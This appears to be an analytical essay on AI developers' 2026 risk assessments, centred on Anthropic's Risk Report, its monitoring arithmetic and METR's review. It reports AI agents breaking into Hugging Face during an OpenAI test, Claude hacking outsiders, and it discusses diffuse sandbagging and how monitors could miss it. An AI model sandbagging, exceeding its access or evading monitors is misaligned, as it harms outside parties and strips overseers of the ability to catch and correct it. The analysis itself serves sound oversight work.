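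This matters most for diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic had said in February that its limited dependence on AI for safety research was a weak protection and would weaken further as it developed research agents. The estimate that sandbagging would at most quadruple the time an experiment took assumed that people were involved in the work. If an agent plans, runs and interprets an experiment, perhaps nobody will know how long it should have taken.

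Anthropic did raise its overall rating, though it cited incidents of another kind. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "very low", after correcting a summary that had said "low". The error suggests that the difference between the two ratings is small or poorly defined. In August, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It had no plans to release Model 2, an internal model that seemed to be more powerful than its best released one, but it was not slowing development generally.

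The Hugging Face break-in also tested one of Anthropic's February assumptions, although OpenAI's agents carried it out. Anthropic had reasoned that if a harmful plan spread to hundreds of copies of a model over several days, someone would probably notice in time, because most routes to catastrophe need at least a few days to become irreversible. OpenAI had about three days between its agents' first messages and the intrusion, but did not use that time to stop them. This doesn't refute Anthropic's reasoning about its own systems, because OpenAI's agents were working in a test, where people saw less of their messages than employees see when they use Claude Code.

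Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased model, has a more formal structure. It divides misalignment into known kinds, unknown kinds that affect a model's behaviour everywhere, and unknown kinds that appear only in certain situations. For each, it considers how likely the problem is and how likely the safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic considers severe, pervasive unknown misalignment very unlikely, but thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it existed. This is a more general version of the February reasoning about diffuse sandbagging, and it relies heavily on the model's inclinations and much less on everything else.

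Anthropic then splits the harm that could arise from its own use of the models, from known misalignment and the situational kind, into three groups, and argues each separately:

| Group | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Reversible harm other than diffuse sandbagging | Monitors will probably catch at least one of several attempts, and people will respond |
| Diffuse sandbagging | It is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself, and people may still catch it |
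| Irreversible harm | Safeguards will probably stop it before it is complete |

The first argument has four steps. A model that causes harm will probably try several times, many of the attempts will happen where Anthropic is monitoring, monitors will catch at least one, and the company will then prevent the rest. The first three steps correspond to n, p and d. For example, if a model makes 20 attempts, half are monitored, and monitors catch 30% of those, the chance of catching at least one is 96%.

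The fourth step is new. If the company responded adequately to only 80% of such discoveries, the chance of stopping the harm would fall to 77%. This step can fail even when the monitoring works, as happened when OpenAI's staff let their test continue after an alert.

Anthropic treats diffuse sandbagging separately because the third step applies to it differently. It also admits that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, which makes Anthropic's evidence about known misalignment weaker for this pathway than for the others.

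### Criticism and other developers

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was limited because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto or redact what METR published. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sums up METR's response as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

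A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether its argument is coherent, but would need records of what the monitors caught and missed to check whether monitoring deserves its rating. METR had much more access for its review of automated research, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect later reviews to have different terms.

Mowshowitz was sceptical when Anthropic began publishing the reports but has since changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he calls the August edition a moderately positive surprise because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. His approval assumes that the company did not leave out the worst.

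OpenAI and Google DeepMind have organised their risk assessments differently, around what a model can do. The safety frameworks they published in 2025 set thresholds for abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and required stronger safeguards above them. These thresholds are closest to Anthropic's complexity scale. Two failures that need the same ability fall on the same side of a threshold, even if one takes a single act and the other takes thousands. Thresholds suit failures that are difficult to cause, but diffuse sandbagging is rated low in complexity, so a threshold for advanced abilities could miss it.

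The most specific criticism of Anthropic is about how it explains incidents. Nathan Calvin, whose objections Mowshowitz reproduces, points to a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. Calvin says Anthropic later backed away from the letter.

The ratings across the whole table depend on which explanation is correct. If the cause was only a badly configured test, Anthropic can fix the settings and keep its ratings. If the model's inclinations contributed, the protection that Anthropic rates as strong against diffuse sandbagging, corrupted training data and skewed government decisions is weaker than it assumed for all three.
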